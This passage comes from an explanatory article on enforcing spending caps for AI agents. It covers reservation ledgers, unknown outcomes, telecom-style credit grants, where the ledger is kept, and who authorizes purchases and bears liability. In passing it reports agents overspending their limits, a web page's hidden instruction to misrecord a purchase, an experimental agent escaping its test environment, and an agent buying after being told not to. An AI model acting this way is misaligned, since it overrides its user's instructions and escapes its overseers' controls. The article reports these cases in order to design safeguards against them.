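        if hold is settled or released: refuse
        if evidence does not rule out a charge: refuse
        H = H - hold.max
        hold becomes released
```

The program can release a hold based on the blockchain's final record after the signature has expired, or on its own record that it never sent the payment. A timeout isn't enough evidence. If the program has neither record, it changes the hold from open to unknown and leaves the totals unchanged.

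The reservation has to come before the work. *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?* (Bartak, 2026) describes two runs with a one-cent limit that stopped only after their estimated usage reached 48 and 40 cents. These figures are estimates of subscription usage, not bills. Bartak acknowledges that the test protocol was wrong to call this a reservation, because the software stopped the runs after they had crossed the limit.

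### A trace on a 20-dollar budget

The following run includes a normal purchase, a retry, a late charge and a job whose outcome stays unknown. As before, A is the available balance.

| Line | Event | P | ΣH | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program reserves 6 for a translation | 0 | 6 | 14 |
| 2 | The translator charges 4 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| 3 | The program reserves 5 for a data set | 4 | 5 | 11 |
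| 4 | The reply gets lost, and a retry with the same key returns the same hold | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| 5 | The data seller charges 5 | 9 | 0 | 11 |
| 6 | The program reserves 3 for images | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| 7 | The image seller doesn't reply within a minute, so the hold becomes unknown | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| 8 | The program reserves 4 for an analysis | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| 9 | The program crashes after sending the job, and marks the hold unknown when it restarts | 9 | 7 | 4 |
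| 10 | The agent requests 5 for a report: refuse | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| 11 | Three hours later, the image seller charges 2 | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| 12 | The agent requests 5 for the report again: approve | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| 13 | The report seller charges 5 | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The agent has spent 16 dollars, and the other 4 stay reserved for the analysis. If its seller charges the full 4 dollars next week, the total will be 20.

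The refusal in line 10 delayed the report by three hours. If the program had instead freed both unknown holds, the agent would have had 11 dollars available at that point. It could have spent all 11, reaching the 20-dollar limit, and the charges for the images and the analysis could then have raised the total to 26 dollars.

### When nobody knows whether the job ran

The analysis in the trace follows a rule from *Agent libOS*. The runtime releases a reservation only if the work certainly did not start. If the work may have started and there is no better measurement of what it used, the runtime counts the maximum as spent.

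To know that work did not start, the runtime has to save a record before it sends anything. In a single database transaction, it checks the permission, reserves the maximum and writes down what it is about to do. After a crash, it finds one of three situations:

| Saved record | What may have happened | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| None | The runtime sent nothing | Nothing to correct |
| A prepared request, with certainty that sending never began | The runtime sent nothing | Release the reservation |
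| A request that the runtime may have sent | The provider may have done the work | Mark the outcome unknown and count the maximum |

Under this rule, the runtime never treats a missing reply, a timeout or a crashed process as proof that nothing happened. It also doesn't resend the request when it restarts, because the provider may already have acted on it. If the developers have built a way to look up the provider's receipts, the runtime can use a receipt to find out what happened. In the trace, if the runtime found a receipt for $1.50, it would settle the analysis at that amount and return $2.50 to the budget.

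The rule can tie up a lot of money that nobody has spent. If a provider goes down while ten 2-dollar jobs are running, the whole 20-dollar budget becomes unavailable, even if the provider never bills for any of them. An owner who needs a hard cap has to accept this, but can limit the effect by using smaller holds and providers that issue receipts.

*Agent libOS* applies the rule to calls and tokens, and warns that its counters don't represent the provider's bill. One reservation covers a model call and any retries the software makes while sending it. Suppose a call can cost up to 10 cents and the software may send it three times. The provider might bill all three attempts, so a ledger in dollars has to reserve 30 cents or open a separate hold for each attempt.

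### Small holds that the seller renews

Prepaid mobile data is a precedent for reserving a little at a time. Bertz (2019), in *Diameter Credit-Control Application*, sets out the standard method, also numbered RFC 8506. Suppose a customer has 10 dollars of credit and data costs 10 cents per megabyte:

1. Before the service starts, the network equipment asks the account server for credit.
2. The server works out the price, reserves 1 dollar and grants 10 megabytes.
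3. The equipment measures the customer's use. When the 10 megabytes run out, it reports this, and the server deducts the dollar and reserves another.
4. When the customer disconnects, the equipment reports the final use and the server returns what is left of the last dollar.

A grant can also have a validity time. When that time runs out, the equipment must report the customer's usage and request another grant, even if some data remains. A card issuer, by contrast, may release an expired hold without knowing whether the merchant will still charge the card.

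The server sizes each grant for the worst case. If the price might rise to 20 cents per megabyte before the customer uses the data, a $1 reservation covers only 5 megabytes.

Small grants cause a problem of their own, which the standard calls credit fragmentation. A customer who uses several services at once needs a separate reservation for each, and together these can tie up much of the account. The server can instead grant one pool of credit that all the services share. An agent could use a 1-dollar pool for two models, one costing 10 dollars per million output tokens and the other 2 dollars. If C₁ and C₂ are the tokens it has used from each, the pool is empty when

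5 × C₁ + C₂ ≥ 500,000

The agent can take 100,000 tokens from the expensive model, 500,000 from the cheap one, or any mixture that costs a dollar.

In a phone network, the operator or a partner under contract measures usage. An agent often has no such contract with the seller and has to rely on the seller's count. Small grants limit the loss if the seller lies about that count, because the seller can take no more than the current grant before the payment program has to approve another.

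### How small a grant should be

Suppose an agent has a 20-dollar budget for jobs that usually cost 60 cents but can cost up to 5 dollars. Each renewal takes 50 milliseconds, and the job pauses while the program checks the budget.

| Grant | Renewals per 60-cent job | Added delay | Most that a lost reply ties up | Jobs that can start at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 0 | None | $5.00 | 4 |
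| $0.20 | 2 | 0.1 seconds | $0.20 | 100 |
| $0.05 | 11 | 0.55 seconds | $0.05 | 400 |
| $0.01 | 59 | 2.95 seconds | $0.01 | 2,000 |

The 20-cent grant is probably the best of these. If one job in a hundred ends without a clear outcome, the 5-dollar hold ties up an average of 5 cents per job, while the 20-cent grant ties up 0.2 cents. A 1-cent grant reduces that amount by less than 0.2 cents and adds almost three seconds.

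The agent still shouldn't start all 100 jobs that the 20-cent grants allow. Each job needs 60 cents, so the budget would run out with each a third finished. The agent should start at most 33 jobs, and fewer if some are likely to cost more.

Renewals protect the buyer, much as the payment checkpoints that Ling and colleagues propose protect the seller. The formula given earlier for the best checkpoint interval assumes that every call ends with a buyer who disconnects or doesn't pay. An appendix to their paper adds the probability q that this happens:

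D = √(T × c / (p × q))

The researchers found the best interval between checkpoints to be about 970 tokens. With their average answer of 2,340 tokens and a price of a millionth of a dollar per token, that implies a checkpoint cost of about 0.04 cents. If only one call in a hundred ends without payment, the best interval is ten times as long, or 9,700 tokens. Almost every answer in their workload is likely to be shorter than that, so with customers this honest, settling once at the end would be justified.

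In 100 test interruptions, the seller lost an average of 0.047 cents, about half the maximum for one interval. A typical call took about a second, so waiting about a second for the blockchain to confirm each of its two checkpoints would roughly triple the call's length.

### Where to keep the ledger

An agent may buy from shops with a card, pay for data from a wallet and reach its language models through a proxy. A different party could keep the ledger for each route, and each ledger would have different gaps.

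| Ledger keeper | What its records include | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Card issuer | Authorizations and charges on its cards, with merchant and amount | Wallet payments, other cards and usually the items in an order |
| Wallet provider | Every payment it signs, including ceilings that no seller has charged yet | Card purchases and prepaid credit with model providers |
| Proxy before the model provider | Each call, its text and its token count | Purchases from shops and any call that bypasses the proxy |
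| Contract | Deposits, captures and refunds | Vouchers that no seller has submitted, and everything paid outside the contract |

If the issuer, the wallet provider and the proxy each enforce a 20-dollar limit on a separate payment route, the agent can spend 60 dollars in total. Dividing the 20 dollars among the three routes would restore the cap, but the agent could then run out of money on one route while some remained unused on another.

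A better arrangement is a single owner's ledger that covers every route. The wallet signs a payment, and the proxy forwards a call, only after that ledger has reserved the money. Some card issuers can also ask the owner's software to approve each purchase. A contract can't easily read a private ledger, so the program has to count the full amount of each deposit when signing it. The limits on the individual routes are still worth setting in case the shared ledger fails.

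The agent also needs its own payment credentials. If it shares its owner's card, the issuer can't easily tell which purchases belong to which budget. In August 2026, the financial technology company Mercury launched cards that let agents pay without using a person's card, according to *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS.

A proxy run by another company creates a conflict of interest. *TrustedARI* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that services such as OpenRouter hold the keys and prepaid credit for many model providers and can read every query and answer. The agent can't check whether its request went to the expensive model it paid for or to a cheaper one. A proxy may also overstate usage to charge more, while an agent that reports its own usage may understate it.

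*TrustedARI* addresses this by having the agent and the proxy build each encrypted request together. Only the agent can read the answer, and the agent gives the proxy a mathematical proof of the token count that the model provider reported. Building a request this way adds 0.19 seconds of computing time. The method assumes the model provider is honest, so it doesn't detect a false count from the provider. An owner who runs the proxy avoids the conflict between agent and proxy without this method.

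The language model must not keep the ledger. It can lose track of a purchase when its software shortens the conversation, and in Heng's experiment agents overspent even when they were shown the correct count. A web page can also contain hidden instructions that tell the model to record a 10-dollar purchase as 1 dollar. *Agent libOS* therefore treats everything the model writes as a request, which ordinary software accepts or refuses.

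The ledger should also run on a system that the agent can't change, because an agent that can edit its own limit has no cap. Umoh's *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* describes how an experimental OpenAI agent escaped its test environment in July 2026 and got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent can safely read its balance, though, and may plan better if it does.

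### Within the cap but outside the agent's authority

Even an exact cap lets an agent spend the whole budget on the wrong thing. Umoh gives the example of a nonrefundable flight on the wrong date that costs less than the traveller's maximum. In *Agent libOS*, a budget limits how much permitted work an agent may do but never authorizes the work itself. An owner needs a separate check on what the agent buys.

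Some payment companies think business cards already have the controls that agents need. Ryan Taylor of WEX, a business payments company, argues in PYMNTS's *B2B Payments Already Have the Controls AI Agents Need* (2026) that programmable controls like those on virtual cards could solve one of the hardest problems with agent payments. *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI business payments* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that Corpay, another business payments company, began letting approved agents create virtual cards in July 2026. These cards work under the controls that a business already uses, with an added step to authorize the intended spending. An expert in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* points out that corporate treasury systems already give software limited, logged authority to move money.

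These controls work well when the issuer can check the restriction. If a company approves a $400 purchase from one airline, a card limited to one charge of at most $400 at that airline blocks most other purchases.

The opposing view is that an agent can obey every card limit and still exceed its authority. Suppose a company approves a renewal with one supplier and the agent finds a cheaper one. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), the lower price doesn't make the purchase permissible, because the company approved only the original supplier. Restricting the card to that supplier would prevent this mistake, but a merchant restriction wouldn't stop an agent from booking a flight on the wrong date with an acceptable airline at an acceptable price.

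An agent can also undermine controls that depend on different people doing different jobs. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns about giving one agent access to email, purchasing, accounting and payments. In many companies, one employee chooses the supplier, another approves the order and a third pays. If an agent does all three jobs, a card limit restricts the amount, but nobody independently checks the purchase.

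The second view is more convincing for agents that choose what to buy. A card control can enforce only what the issuer can observe, which usually includes the merchant and the amount but not the travel date. The owner's payment program can check more, because each entry in its list of intended purchases can state the seller, the item and the date. If software can read the seller's offer reliably, the program can compare it with the entry before reserving any money.

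Banks have the same difficulty when a customer disputes a purchase, because they may know what an agent spent but not what the customer authorized. Speakers discussed this problem in November 2026 at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. American Banker quotes an expert who says a bank must confirm that it is dealing with the right person and the right agent, that the agent has permission, and that the customer meant the agent to make the payment. In PYMNTS's *Agentic Payments Are About to Break the Meaning of an Authorized Transaction* (2026), Troy Mann of FIS, which processes payments for banks, similarly asks who gave the machine permission to spend and whether the bank can prove it.

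Proof that an agent disobeyed its user may not exist in any one company's records. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt for under 30 dollars but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop has a valid order and the payment service has a valid charge, but only the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. The article proposes that the provider turn each instruction into limits, such as "no purchase", that other companies' software can check. The user would approve these limits before the agent starts, and the provider would then sign them so that the shop could verify them before accepting an order.

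Another safeguard is to have a person approve purchases. Mastercard's president, Ed McLaughlin, told Umoh that people should be able to refuse a purchase even when the agent has gone wrong. Many companies already require similar approval for payments by staff, and 57 percent of the finance chiefs in a survey that PYMNTS cites require two approvals or a confirming call for outgoing payments. But people can't approve everything an agent buys. If an agent made a purchase every two seconds and each approval took 30 seconds, an hour of buying would need 15 hours of approvals. Approval therefore makes sense above a set price, or when the seller or the item differs from the list.

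Liability between users and agent providers remained unsettled in late 2026. The user's bank is generally not liable in the United States, though Goodwin lists two exceptions: the bank already knew the user had withdrawn the permission, or it broke its own security procedures. In PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a New York enforcement attorney says AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions.

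In June 2026, Representative Bill Foster questioned whether the law was clear enough about payments that an agent makes without authorization (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). A month later, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. The bill would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop ways to verify that a user gave an agent authority. Fortune's article notes that the bill doesn't expressly require records linking the user's instruction to the shop's order and the final charge.

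Insurance could cover some losses without waiting for the law. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's fee from the money it handles for the user. Suppose an agent charges 5 dollars to exchange 1,000 dollars into another currency. If the agent fails, escrow can return the fee, but it can't recover what the agent lost from the 1,000 dollars. Under the paper's proposed standard, an insurer would cover that loss for a premium, and could require the agent's provider to put up collateral first. The insurer would have to estimate how often the agent makes such mistakes, and the standard has no general method for pricing that risk.
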